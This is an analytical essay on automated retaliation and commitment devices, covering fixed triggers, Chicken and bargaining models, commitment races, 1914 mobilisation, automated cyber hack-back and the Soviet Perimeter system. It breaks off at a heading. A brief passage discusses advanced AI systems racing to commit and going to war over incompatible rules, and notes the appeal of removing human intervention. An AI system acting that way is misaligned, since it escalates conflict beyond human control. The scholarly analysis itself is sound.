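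Keeping the trigger secret deters small seizures only until the challenger learns that one is safe. Suppose the challenger knows that the machine responds to any single seizure of a certain size or larger, but thinks the trigger is equally likely to be any number from one to ten districts. Taking one district then carries a 10 per cent chance of war and has an expected value of about −9, so the challenger should hold back. But if a local commander takes a district without orders and nothing happens, the challenger learns that it can take the other nine one at a time without any risk. If the machine responded at random instead, each new seizure would be as risky as the last.

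The challenger may not need the commander's mistake. It can work out that a sensible owner would not set the trigger at one district, because the first false report would start a war.

Keeping the trigger secret also makes the threat less clear, so a challenger who is willing to stay below the trigger might cross it by accident. Human governments manage vagueness better. In the 1950s President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, said that the United States might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, an island held by Taiwan, depending on whether they interpreted the attack as a prelude to an assault on Taiwan itself. They could wait to judge this until an attack came. A programmed trigger cannot be vague in this way, because it is a definite rule even if the adversary doesn't know what it is.

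### Provocation by a third party

A third party might also set off a fixed trigger on purpose. Kahn's example counted nuclear explosions, whoever had caused them, so a third country that wanted to ruin both superpowers could have caused enough explosions to set off the machine. With the Doomsday Machine it would have killed itself too, which would probably have deterred it. The Homicide Pact Machine would be more tempting, because a third country could hope to survive it. An ally might also want to set off a trigger to make its protector fight its enemy. In the example of the ten districts, it would only have to send soldiers in the enemy's uniform to occupy three of them.

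The owner could require proof of who was responsible before the machine responded, but aggressors often disguise their seizures. Schelling described the Soviet bloc's use of "volunteers" as an attempt to sneak under the fence instead of climbing over it. Maass recounts that the "little green men" who appeared in Crimea in 2014 caught the local authorities unprepared. Disguised troops can take the districts without setting off the machine if the rule demands strong proof of identity, but an impostor can start a war if it accepts weak proof. A human investigator faces the same problem, but can wait for better evidence.

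### Smaller punishments and human judgement

Maass recommends that defenders rely on denial and on a range of lesser punishments, because a threat of war over a minor loss is hard to believe. In his model, a defender puts up with a seizure if responding would harm it by more than *v*(*i* + *x*), where *v* is the chance that responding will reverse the seizure, *i* is what the defender has just lost, and *x* is what it expects to lose later as a result.

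In the example, a district is worth 2 to the defender and war costs 100, so the defender would accept losing one district even if it expected to lose the other nine and war were certain to prevent this. A lesser response that costs 5 and has an even chance of success is worthwhile if *i* + *x* is more than 10, which means the defender expects to lose more than four further districts. An aggressor therefore has good reason to insist that each slice is the last. Maass's example is Hitler, who used the principle of national self-determination to justify annexing Austria.

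Lesser punishments sometimes work. In June 1945, French troops occupied part of northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew. Schelling says this worked because the French depended completely on American supplies. Russia was less dependent on the West when it annexed Crimea in 2014. Its prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea.

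Such punishments are easier to believe than a nuclear response, but an aggressor may decide that the gains outweigh them. In the example, a guaranteed penalty of 1.5 per district would deter the challenger, but a guaranteed penalty of 0.5 would not. A government could automate some of these penalties too, for instance with sanctions that begin when satellites detect new construction on a disputed island. A false report would cost money, but the government could apologise and lift the sanctions.

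The remaining option is to automate only the response to a very large attack and leave everything smaller to people. They can investigate, excuse a lost patrol, or reply in kind. As an example of replying in kind, Altman suggests that if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls, Japan could occupy the smaller ones. He thinks tripwire forces are often the best deterrent to a fait accompli. With a few soldiers in each district, the challenger could not take one without attacking them. But he warns that deploying such forces can itself be a provocation, and that American tripwires may not be worth the risks and costs.

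Automating retaliation only for attacks above a set limit avoids starting a nuclear war over a border post, but an aggressor can still doubt that the defender will retaliate against anything smaller. The aggressor may even take the limit as a sign that smaller seizures are safe. If the limit were a nuclear attack on the homeland, as advocates usually want, all 112 of the land grabs that Altman counted would have fallen below it.

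## When both sides commit in advance

If automated threats work for one government, its rival will want them too. In the game of Chicken, a driver who throws away the steering wheel wins only because the other driver can still swerve. If both drivers throw away their steering wheels, they crash, although neither wanted to.

Two automated systems can coexist indefinitely if each responds only to a nuclear attack on its owner's homeland. The danger comes when their conditions for holding fire cannot both be met. Suppose two countries claim the same island, and each programs its missiles to launch on Friday unless its own troops hold the island alone. The two countries can't both hold it alone, so at least one side's missiles will launch.

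### The cost of a second machine

With the earlier payoffs for Chicken, a side that commits alone gains 10 and the other loses 20. If both commit, each loses 100. If neither commits, assume they settle on terms worth 0 to each. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice.

If the other side commits with probability *p*, committing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 10 − 110*p*, and not committing is worth −20*p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1/9, so each side commits with probability 1/9 in the symmetric equilibrium, where both sides behave alike.

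| Outcome | Probability | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side commits | 79% | 0 each |
| One side commits | 20% | +10 and −20 |
| Both sides commit | 1.2% | −100 each |

Each side gets −2.2 on average, so both would be better off if neither could commit. Over twenty independent crises, the chance of at least one collision is 1 − (80/81)²⁰, or about 22 per cent.

These figures assume that both sides have the same payoffs and know them, that commitments always work and nobody can undo them, and that each side correctly estimates how often the other commits. The last assumption matters most. If each side believed that the other would commit only 5 per cent of the time, it would expect a payoff of 4.5 from committing and −1 from holding back. Both would then commit, and the collision would be certain.

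Collisions never happen in the game's two other equilibria, where only one side commits, but each government wants to be that side.

The results depend on the stakes as well.

| Crisis | How often each side commits | Collision in one crisis | At least one collision in twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 11% | 1.2% | 22% |
| Collision costs 1,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Lone committer gains 50 | 38% | 15% | 96% |
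| Yielding costs 60 | 20% | 4% | 56% |

A worse war makes both sides more cautious, and in this game it even lowers the average loss from collisions. A larger prize or a more painful retreat makes them bolder, and crises with those stakes are also the ones in which a government would most want a machine.

### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first firm offer there gets the better deal. If a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house is first to say "$16,000, cross my heart", the seller can only accept or refuse, and accepts. If the seller first commits to $19,000, the buyer pays that.

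Now suppose they bargain by letter, and a vow binds its writer as soon as he signs it. The buyer may sign a vow to pay no more than $16,000 when the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. They then lose a sale they both wanted. Schelling thought that fear of this would discourage people from committing.

He also remarked that the real world has no simple, universal way for people or nations to bind themselves. Most methods are ambiguous or only occasionally available. Reliable automated retaliation would bring governments closer to the society in his example, where commitments are easy to make and so collisions are easier to cause.

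The risk that both sides commit depends on how fast news travels. Suppose each government will commit at a random moment during a ten-day crisis unless it has already heard that the other has done so. If news takes an hour to arrive, the chance that both commit is about 0.8 per cent. If it takes a day, the chance is 19 per cent, and if it takes three days, 51 per cent. Disbelief has the same effect as delay, because a government that dismisses its rival's announcement will go ahead as if it had heard nothing. Since software is hard to verify, disbelief may be a bigger problem than slow communications.

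A side may even prefer not to hear about the other's commitment. Schelling noted that a party known to be unreachable by messages has an advantage, because the other side's commitment cannot deter it. If both governments made themselves unreachable, neither would learn in time that the other was committed.

Once both sides are committed, both want a way out, but they disagree about which one because each way of undoing the commitments favours one side. People can sometimes get out of a commitment by reinterpreting what they promised. For example, a union that demanded a wage rise can accept better fringe benefits and claim to have won. Reinterpreting the commitment would not stop a sealed machine with a fixed trigger.

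### Why both sides may try anyway

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982 and found that even sensible parties might not avoid a collision. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) uses a slightly simpler version. Two parties each demand a share of a pie. If the demands add up to more than the whole pie, each party learns privately whether it can back down without loss or would lose more than the pie is worth by doing so. If both are in the second position, neither backs down and they get nothing.

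Suppose each party has a 20 per cent chance of being stuck, and the other side has asked for half. Asking for half as well is safe and worth 0.5. Asking for almost everything leads to one of four situations:

| Situation | Probability | Payoff from asking for almost everything |
|---|---|---|
| Both are stuck | 4% | 0 |
| Only the greedy party is stuck | 16% | Almost 1 |
| Only the other party is stuck | 16% | 0.5 |
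| Neither is stuck | 64% | At least 0.5 |

The average is about 0.56, so being greedy is the better choice. Dutta shows that whenever the chance of being stuck is below one half, every equilibrium includes some risk of disagreement. A low chance of being stuck makes the problem worse because each party can expect that the other will probably be able to give way.

Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached an even gloomier conclusion in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). In their model, an attempt to commit succeeds with a fixed probability, however much the party demands. If success is uncertain, both parties try to commit to taking everything. If each attempt had a 90 per cent chance of success, they would fail to agree 81 per cent of the time.

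This result does not apply directly to nuclear crises. In the bargaining model, a party facing a demand for everything gets nothing whether it yields or talks fail, so it might as well try to commit. In Chicken, a player loses 20 by yielding but 100 in a collision. Both sides would always try to commit only if each attempt had less than a one-in-nine chance of success. With more reliable machines, they would try less often, and the chance of a collision would stay at 1.2 per cent.

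Uncertainty about whether the machines will work is more dangerous when governments misjudge the odds. Suppose each government thinks its rival's machine has only a 5 per cent chance of working, when the true figure is 95. Both will commit, and about 90 per cent of such crises will end in a collision.

Dutta also found that disagreement can disappear when the cost of backing down can take any value, high costs are common enough, and both parties learn the cost almost exactly after making their demands. A party that asks for more makes it harder for the other to give in, which discourages large demands. This seems a reasonable description of two politicians facing their voters, but it fits automated systems less well because whether a machine works depends on its engineering, not on how much its owner has asked for.

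Experiments suggest that people are better at avoiding incompatible commitments than the theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs of people divide 12 euros. One person proposed a division and the other accepted or rejected it. In one version, both could first commit simultaneously and irrevocably to a minimum share. Chlaß and Miettinen's preferred theory predicted that the responder would claim 10 euros and the proposer would not commit. Instead, both tended to commit to an equal split, and in the later rounds they lost almost no money to failed bargains.

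This is encouraging, but there is an obvious fair way to split 12 euros, and governments that claim the same island usually disagree about what would be fair. Chlaß and Miettinen also report an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment. If governments behaved like that, making the machines visible would do little to prevent collisions.

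Commitments that can lapse are safer than permanent ones. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models parties who start with incompatible commitments and agree once one of them lapses. Suppose a standoff carries a 1 per cent weekly risk of war, and each side's commitment has a 10 per cent chance of lapsing each week. The chance of war before either lapses is about 5 per cent. If neither commitment can lapse, the standoff eventually ends in war.

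### The race to commit first

If the first commitment wins, each government wants to commit earlier than its rival. A government that expects its rival to commit on the fifth day of a crisis will commit on the fourth. The rival, foreseeing this, will choose the third, and so on until both commit in peacetime. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could get into such a race. He calls agents who judge actions only by their consequences both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone likely to yield and yield to anyone whose threat is credible.

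The race to commit first is harmful even if the commitments never collide, because whoever commits early knows less. A government that writes its rule ten years before a crisis must guess what the dispute will be about. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but adopt slightly different definitions of a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they go to war.

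Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives competitors a reason to delegate more to machines. This would probably speed up the race, since changing a program takes much less time than passing a law or building a fort.

Racing to commit first makes sense only if the side that loses the race gives way. A government could try to remove the other side's reason to race by adopting a policy of ignoring commitments, but the other side has to know about the policy in advance. Schelling wrote that the time to show disbelief or obstinacy is before the other side commits, since afterwards it only makes the disaster certain. A policy of always refusing is also a commitment, so two governments could end up in conflict by adopting incompatible versions of it.

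Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a less drastic policy in reply to Kokotajlo. Two people are dividing $10, and one insists on $6. The other, who thinks $5 is fair, accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. The greedy person then gets slightly less than $5 on average, and would have done better to ask for $5.

In Chicken, a government applying the same idea would defy a committed opponent just over one time in eleven, which would make committing worth slightly less than 0 to the opponent. If the opponent committed anyway, the government would get about −27 on average by following this policy and −20 by yielding, so it would be tempted to yield. It would therefore need a way to bind itself to the gamble, and its opponent would have to believe that it was bound. But if the policy failed to prevent a commitment, the chance of a collision would be 9 per cent, compared with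 100 per cent if the government always defied.

Kokotajlo agreed that truly rational agents would probably handle these situations well, but was not confident that the AI systems people actually build would. The question is still open. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) now has a note from April 2025 in which its writer admits finding a potentially fatal flaw in the argument.

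### Commitments that depend on each other

A government could instead commit to a rule that depends on its rival's rule, like Tennenholtz's programs that read each other's code. For example, its machine could stay off if the rival had adopted the same rule, and switch on otherwise. If both adopt this rule, each side gets 0. A rival that switched its machine on regardless would get −100, and one that left it off regardless would get −20.

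Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that, in two-player games, suitable conditional commitments let the players reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee for itself. The commitments are voluntary, since either player can still play the original game without one.

The theorem also covers bad outcomes. In Chicken, each side can guarantee itself −20 by never committing, so the possible outcomes include peace at 0 each, a complete victory for one side, and a one-in-five chance of mutual destruction. Conditional commitments make cooperation possible, but the two sides still have to agree on an outcome.

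Badly written conditions can also contradict each other. Suppose the first of two machines switches on if, and only if, the second is off, while the second switches on if, and only if, the first is on. If the first is on, the second must be on, so the first must be off. But if the first is off, the second must be off too, so the first must be on. Kalai and colleagues designed their model to avoid such circles.

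A larger practical difficulty is that each side must be able to read the other's rule, though not perfectly. If each side has an independent 5 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking that the other has broken the arrangement, there is a 0.25 per cent chance that both machines switch on. Each side then gets about −0.7 on average, which is still better than the −2.2 from deciding in secret.

Governments also have secrets that affect the bargain, such as how much they value a territory. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theorem to players who can promise to reveal private information if the other side does the same. A government would still have to trust that its rival's disclosures were genuine, which is hard between enemies.

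### The mobilisation plans of July 1914

The start of the First World War is the obvious historical comparison. The great powers had detailed railway timetables for moving millions of reservists that were hard to change at short notice. Russian staff officers warned that mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone would disrupt any later mobilisation against Germany. Germany planned to attack France first, through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia, and its general staff had stopped updating its alternative plan for an eastern campaign in 1913. The attack on France relied on Russia being slow to mobilise, so Russian preparations put Germany under immediate pressure.

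Leaders could still change some things. Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II, then approved it again the next day. France kept its troops about ten kilometres back from the German border. On 1 August, Wilhelm briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east. Moltke replied that this was impossible, but Wilhelm still halted the advance into Luxembourg for several hours, until he learned that Britain had made no such offer. A German railway general, Hermann von Staab, later argued that the railways could have moved much of the army east.

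Historians disagree about how much the plans mattered. A. J. P. Taylor blamed the timetables for turning a crisis into a general war. Marc Trachtenberg replied that leaders chose mobilisation knowing it would probably mean war. Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on the ambitions of Germany's leaders, while Christopher Clark spread responsibility among several governments. Hammond and colleagues mention another hypothesis, that war came partly because Germany feared Russia's growing power and Russia could not credibly commit to restraint.

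The comparison with Chicken is therefore loose. The governments mobilised one after another, largely in view of each other, and mainly to be ready to fight. Russia did hope that mobilising would restrain Austria-Hungary, but the tsar could cancel the order overnight, so the order did not bind him. Germany's most rigid step, an early attack on the Belgian fortress city of Liège, could not have deterred anyone because it was secret. Even the German chancellor seems to have learned of it only at the end of July. The case is good evidence that rigid plans leave leaders with less time and fewer options, but much weaker evidence that commitments made to frighten an opponent can start a war by themselves.

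### Collisions that nobody intended

Automated systems can also start a conflict when neither side meant to threaten anyone. Suppose two countries have defensive software that raises its own alert level whenever the other side's forces look more dangerous. If each response is 10 per cent larger than the last, a small initial increase grows nearly sevenfold after twenty responses, whereas if each is 10 per cent smaller, the increases shrink to about an eighth of the original size. Each system might look sensible when tested alone, and a false alarm in either could start the escalation.

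Financial markets have had accidents of this sort. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that fast trading algorithms probably did not cause the crash, but made it worse by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market. The exchange interrupted the process by briefly halting trading, but two hostile armed forces have no shared authority that could halt them both.

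When deliberate commitments collide, each owner has accepted some risk in the hope of making the other yield, and earlier or clearer announcements might have prevented the collision. Announcements would not help owners who do not realise that their systems can provoke each other, and these owners run the risk without gaining any deterrence. They would do better to limit how far a system can escalate before a person must approve the next step, and to agree with their rivals on a way to stop both systems at once.

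## Automated cyber retaliation as a deterrent

Cyberspace looks like the easiest place to automate retaliation. Cyberattacks are far more common than nuclear attacks, so an automated system would respond often, and adversaries could learn from experience that the threat was real. Mistaken retaliation would also usually do much less harm. However, cyberspace is also where a defender is least likely to know who attacked.

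People use "automated cyber response" to mean three different things.

| Response | Where it acts | What the defender must know | How it could deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The defender's own network | That the traffic is hostile | The attack fails |
| Disruption | The machines carrying out the attack | Which machines those are | The attacker loses equipment and time |
| Punishment | Anything the responsible state values | Who ordered the attack | The state pays a price afterwards |

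The law treats the first row differently from the other two. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, notes that organisations may lawfully block traffic on their own networks, while offensive operations typically involve acting on someone else's.

Blocking deters by denial, so automating it adds speed but does not solve a credibility problem. For example, the US Army's Project Griffin aims to develop AI agents that can autonomously detect and respond to threats on Army networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Only disruption and punishment can serve as retaliatory commitments, because a government might decide against them when the time came. "Hack-back" usually means disruption, an operation against the systems an attack appears to have come from.

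### The case for an automatic penalty

Cyberattacks are getting faster. MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign* reports that the FBI has seen attackers go from targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Lieutenant General Thomas Hensley, who commands the US Air Force's cyber forces, says in ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Cyber Reveals Plan to Fight Hastening Cyberattacks* that AI now cuts months or years of preparation to minutes and seconds.

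Attackers also expect to go unpunished. The Cipher Brief's *The Forty-Year Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address* puts successful prosecutions of foreign ransomware operators in 2025 in the low double digits worldwide, although ransomware brings in more than $1 billion a year. In the early 2000s, hackers stole Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software in a breach later named Titan Rain, and the United States did not retaliate. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes this to the difficulty of establishing who was responsible.

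Most cyberattacks also seem too small to be worth a confrontation, so a government that decides case by case may let nearly all of them pass. An automated system would impose the penalty every time. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) offers some theoretical support for this, finding that a defender deters better if it can commit to a retaliatory strategy in advance.

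Speed is a much better reason to automate blocking than to automate punishment. A block has to happen before the data leave the network, but a penalty that comes a month later can deter just as well if attackers are sure it will come. The delay also gives investigators time to work out who was responsible, while a system that retaliates immediately has to rely on an initial attribution that may be wrong.

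### How good the guess has to be

Suppose that a machine hacks back after every attack and always picks a target. Attackers' gains are spread evenly between 0 and 20.

| Event | Attacker | Defender | Innocent party |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no response | Gain of 0 to 20 | −20 | 0 |
| Attack, hack-back hits the attacker | Gain minus 20 | −15 | 0 |
| Attack, hack-back hits an innocent party | Gain of 0 to 20 | −50 | −20 |

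Hitting the attacker cuts the attack short and reduces the defender's losses by 5, but hitting an innocent party adds 30 to those losses through compensation, lost goodwill and perhaps reprisals.

Let *k* be the probability that the machine picks the right target. An attacker expects to lose 20*k*, so it attacks only if it would gain more than that, which is true of a fraction 1 − *k* of attackers. The defender loses an average of 15*k* + 50(1 − *k*), or 50 − 35*k*, from each attack. The defender's expected payoff per potential attacker is therefore −(1 − *k*)(50 − 35*k*). Without the machine, everyone attacks and the payoff is −20.

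| Chance of correct attribution | Potential attackers who still attack | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | −34.4 |
| 43% | 57% | −20 |
| 50% | 50% | −16.3 |
| 70% | 30% | −7.7 |
| 90% | 10% | −1.9 |

If the defender identified the attacker correctly less than about 43 per cent of the time, it would do better never to respond. If hitting an innocent party added 300 to its loss instead of 30, as it might if the victim were a nuclear power, the defender would need to be right about 77 per cent of the time for responding to be worthwhile. False alarms increase the average loss because every possible target is then innocent. With the added loss at 30 and accuracy at 90 per cent, one false alarm for every ten potential attackers would raise the average loss from 1.9 to 4.9.

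First guesses about who was behind a cyberattack have been badly wrong. In 1998 the Pentagon found intruders in its networks while preparing for possible military action against Iraq. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq. Baliga and colleagues recount that the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to imitate a Russian attack.

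Attackers also deliberately make attribution less accurate. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics from North Korean internet addresses. North Korea was a good choice to blame because it was already a suspect. Baliga and colleagues show that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts away from the others, who then attack more. A machine programmed to favour the usual suspect when attributing attacks would make attacking safer for everyone else, and might also let a third party deliberately provoke a conflict.

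A defender would do better with a machine that retaliates only when the evidence is clear. Suppose that 60 per cent of attacks leave clear evidence, which identifies the attacker correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the rest leave five equally likely suspects. Attackers don't know in advance which kind of evidence they will leave. A machine that responds to every attack hits the right party 65 per cent of the time and gives the defender a payoff of −9.5. A machine that responds only to clear evidence hits the attacker after 57 per cent of attacks and an innocent party after 3 per cent, for a payoff of −7.8. It deters fewer attackers but makes far fewer mistakes. Baliga and colleagues likewise conclude that a defender who commits in advance may do best to retaliate less after an ambiguous attack.

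A government could also leave attribution to investigators and automate only the penalty, for example with sanctions that begin as soon as the investigators name a state. This would keep human judgement about who was responsible while countering the temptation to let an attack go unpunished. However, a government that wanted to avoid imposing the penalty could decline to name anyone.

### Innocent machines, unknown effects and secret tools

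Disruption requires less attribution than punishment, since the defender only has to find the attacking machines. But those machines often belong to someone other than the attacker. In 2013 Microsoft acted against Citadel, a network of hijacked computers, and was criticized for harming innocent third parties, according to IR Global's *Is The Cyber Posse A Good Idea?* (2026).

The defender may not know what its own operation will do, either. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked National Security Agency (NSA) documents, has said that NSA hackers accidentally disabled a major Syrian router in 2012 while trying to plant surveillance software in it, which cut the country off from the internet. The agency declined to comment. A tool can also fail because the target has changed its software. If hack-back worked only half the time in the example, the defender's average loss at 90 per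 cent accuracy would rise from 1.9 to 10.6, mostly because fewer attackers would be deterred.

A mild automatic response may weaken deterrence. Baliga and colleagues found that a defender always benefits from gaining a way to retaliate that is more destructive than any it already has, but that gaining a less destructive one can backfire, presumably because attackers then expect the mild response where they had feared a harsh one.

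The need for secrecy makes it hard to show an adversary what an automated cyber weapon can do. A government can parade a missile without making it less useful, but an adversary who sees how a cyber tool works can repair the weakness it exploits. Slides by Baliga and colleagues, published by the research firm NSI (2019), leave open how strategy changes when a weapon works only once. A defender who demonstrates such a weapon may be unable to use it as a threat afterward.

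Regular use of automated cyber retaliation could show that the threat is real, but only if targets realise that somebody is punishing them. When the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site for more than a year, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineering or sabotage by insiders. Retaliation that looks like a breakdown would not deter anyone, so the defender would have to claim responsibility, which might help the target find and remove the tool.

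### MonsterMind

The best-known example of automated hack-back is MonsterMind, a programme that may never have existed in working form. In a 2014 *Wired* interview, reposted by Transcend as *Edward Snowden the Most Wanted Man in the World*, Snowden said that the NSA had the programme and that it would watch internet traffic for signs of a foreign attack and block it automatically. Software had done that for decades, but MonsterMind would also fire back with no human involvement.

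Snowden objected that attackers could disguise their location. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." His example suggests that the software would have struck the machines that seemed to be attacking, which would disrupt an attack rather than punish a state. He also objected that the software would have to monitor nearly all private communications entering the United States.

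*Wired* described MonsterMind as "in the works". The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* called it planned, while The Register's *Snowden on NSA's MonsterMind TERROR* (2014) said the agency had already developed it. All three accounts rely on Snowden, and the NSA declined to comment on the programme. His claim is evidence that people in the agency were at least considering automatic hack-back, but it does not establish that anyone built or activated such a system. Even if they did, it could not have deterred attackers who did not know about it.

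### What governments have authorised

Japan's active cyber defence law, which parliament passed in May 2025, lets police and the Self-Defence Forces enter hostile servers and neutralise them before an attack does damage. These powers took effect on 1 October 2026. Using them requires human approval, with final permission from an independent commission, according to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Active Cyber Defense Bill Clears Lower House* explains that the bill let designated police officers act first in an emergency and notify the commission afterwards. This saves time, but an officer still makes the decision.

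Japanese officials justify the law mainly as a way to disrupt attacks. In TV Asahi's *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始* (2026), one senior figure said it meant moving first and going on the offensive, and compared it to the ability to strike enemy bases. Japan Today's *Japan to enforce cyber measures to neutralize hostile servers* reports that the government's cybersecurity strategy also promises to "proactively defend against and deter cyber threats". Deterrence is therefore one of the government's aims, but a power to act before any damage occurs does little to commit Japan to retaliating afterwards.

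American officials have come closer to arguing from credibility. After the White House published a new cyber strategy in March 2026, an official named Lind said that the United States had to "impose heavy costs" more often and more routinely, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. He added that the response to a cyberattack need not be another cyberattack. An automatic system would provide routine punishment, but Lind was not proposing one, and he denied that the strategy meant private companies would hack back.

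In August President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which creates a government-controlled programme in which vetted firms may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups. Officials must review each operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. The memorandum encourages automation to streamline the programme, but each operation still needs approval. The two directors who approve operations may not authorise any that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

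The programme covers criminals, not states, but it treats a foreign group as independent of its government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. A company could therefore follow the rules and still hit a group that secretly works for a state. The main official reason for the programme is disruption, though the White House also complains of an "absence of meaningful consequences" for attackers in *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Consequences may remain rare if few firms take part. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble of the Administration's Cyber Operations*, Bailey (2026) expects executives at the companies able to work on a large scale to stay away because the legal and operational risks are unclear.

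Companies still may not hack back on their own. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 forbids unauthorised access to other people's computers, even by victims of an attack. A bill to relax this, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, never reached a floor vote. The Cipher Brief's article argues that a hospital should at least be able to interrupt a theft of its data in progress, an argument that does not depend on deterring anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls private hack-back "an incredibly dumb idea" in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* (2026). In *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale warns of misattribution, collateral damage and escalation. Roussey (2026) writes in *A French Perspective on the Trump Administration's New Plan for Cyber Operations* that France, a US ally, considers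 private hack-back unacceptable.

Automatic action on foreign networks seems most likely to come from the military. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that show the US Army trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack adversaries. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that a human was in the loop for all its agents' work. But a board within the command decides which tasks agents may eventually do unsupervised. Eubank argued for using agents because they are fast, saying that one could do in two days what had taken a support officer six months.

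## Do nuclear states automate retaliation to be believed?

Governments have so far mostly kept people in charge of cyber operations on foreign networks. They have more reason to automate nuclear retaliation, because nuclear threats are harder to believe and an enemy's first strike might kill everyone who could order a response. A government that worries its threats won't be believed needs a different kind of system from one that worries its leaders will be killed, so a system's design gives some evidence of why a government built it.

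### How to tell the motives apart

A government that automates retaliation to make its threats credible should announce the system, make it hard to switch off, and attach it to threats that people would otherwise doubt, such as nuclear use in reply to a conventional attack. A government that only wants to be sure of retaliating after its leaders are dead can keep the system secret, leave a person in charge of the last step, and limit the system to attacks that cut off the leadership.

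Announcing an automated system is weak evidence that a government built it for credibility, because a government that fears decapitation also gains if its enemies know that killing its leaders won't help them. Keeping the system secret is stronger evidence that credibility was not the motive. Suppose that 90 per cent of governments seeking credibility would announce their system, and that half of those seeking assured retaliation would. An observer who started at even odds would then put the chance that credibility was the motive at 64 per cent if the system was announced and 17 per cent if it was kept secret.

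An autocrat may automate retaliation to take the decision away from officers whose loyalty he doubts. But if he also gives up his own ability to stop the response, the most likely reason is that he wants an adversary to know he can't back down.

### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest thing to a doomsday machine in the historical record. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who spent 30 years in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff, helped build it and later described it to *Wired*. It entered service in 1985 and worked in five steps, according to *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009).

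1. A high official switched the system on during a crisis. Until then it lay mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
3. If they seemed to find one, the system checked its links to the General Staff's war room. If a link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, the system assumed that someone was alive to give orders and shut down.
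4. If the links were dead, the system passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker. That might be a minister sent there during the crisis, or a 25-year-old junior officer.
5. If the person in the bunker decided to launch, command missiles took off from hardened silos and sent launch orders by radio to the weapons that had survived.

Soviet forces rehearsed the end of this sequence on 13 November 1984. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer and expert on nuclear command, reconstructed the exercise in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) from interviews with American officials and with Russians who had designed and operated the system. By his account, the General Staff sent a message from a mock war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that normally stopped lower ranks from launching, so the station could act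 on its own. It sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, which flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space. A long-range missile in Kazakhstan then launched from its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, which were 40 minutes apart and looked like an unremarkable test.

### How automatic it was

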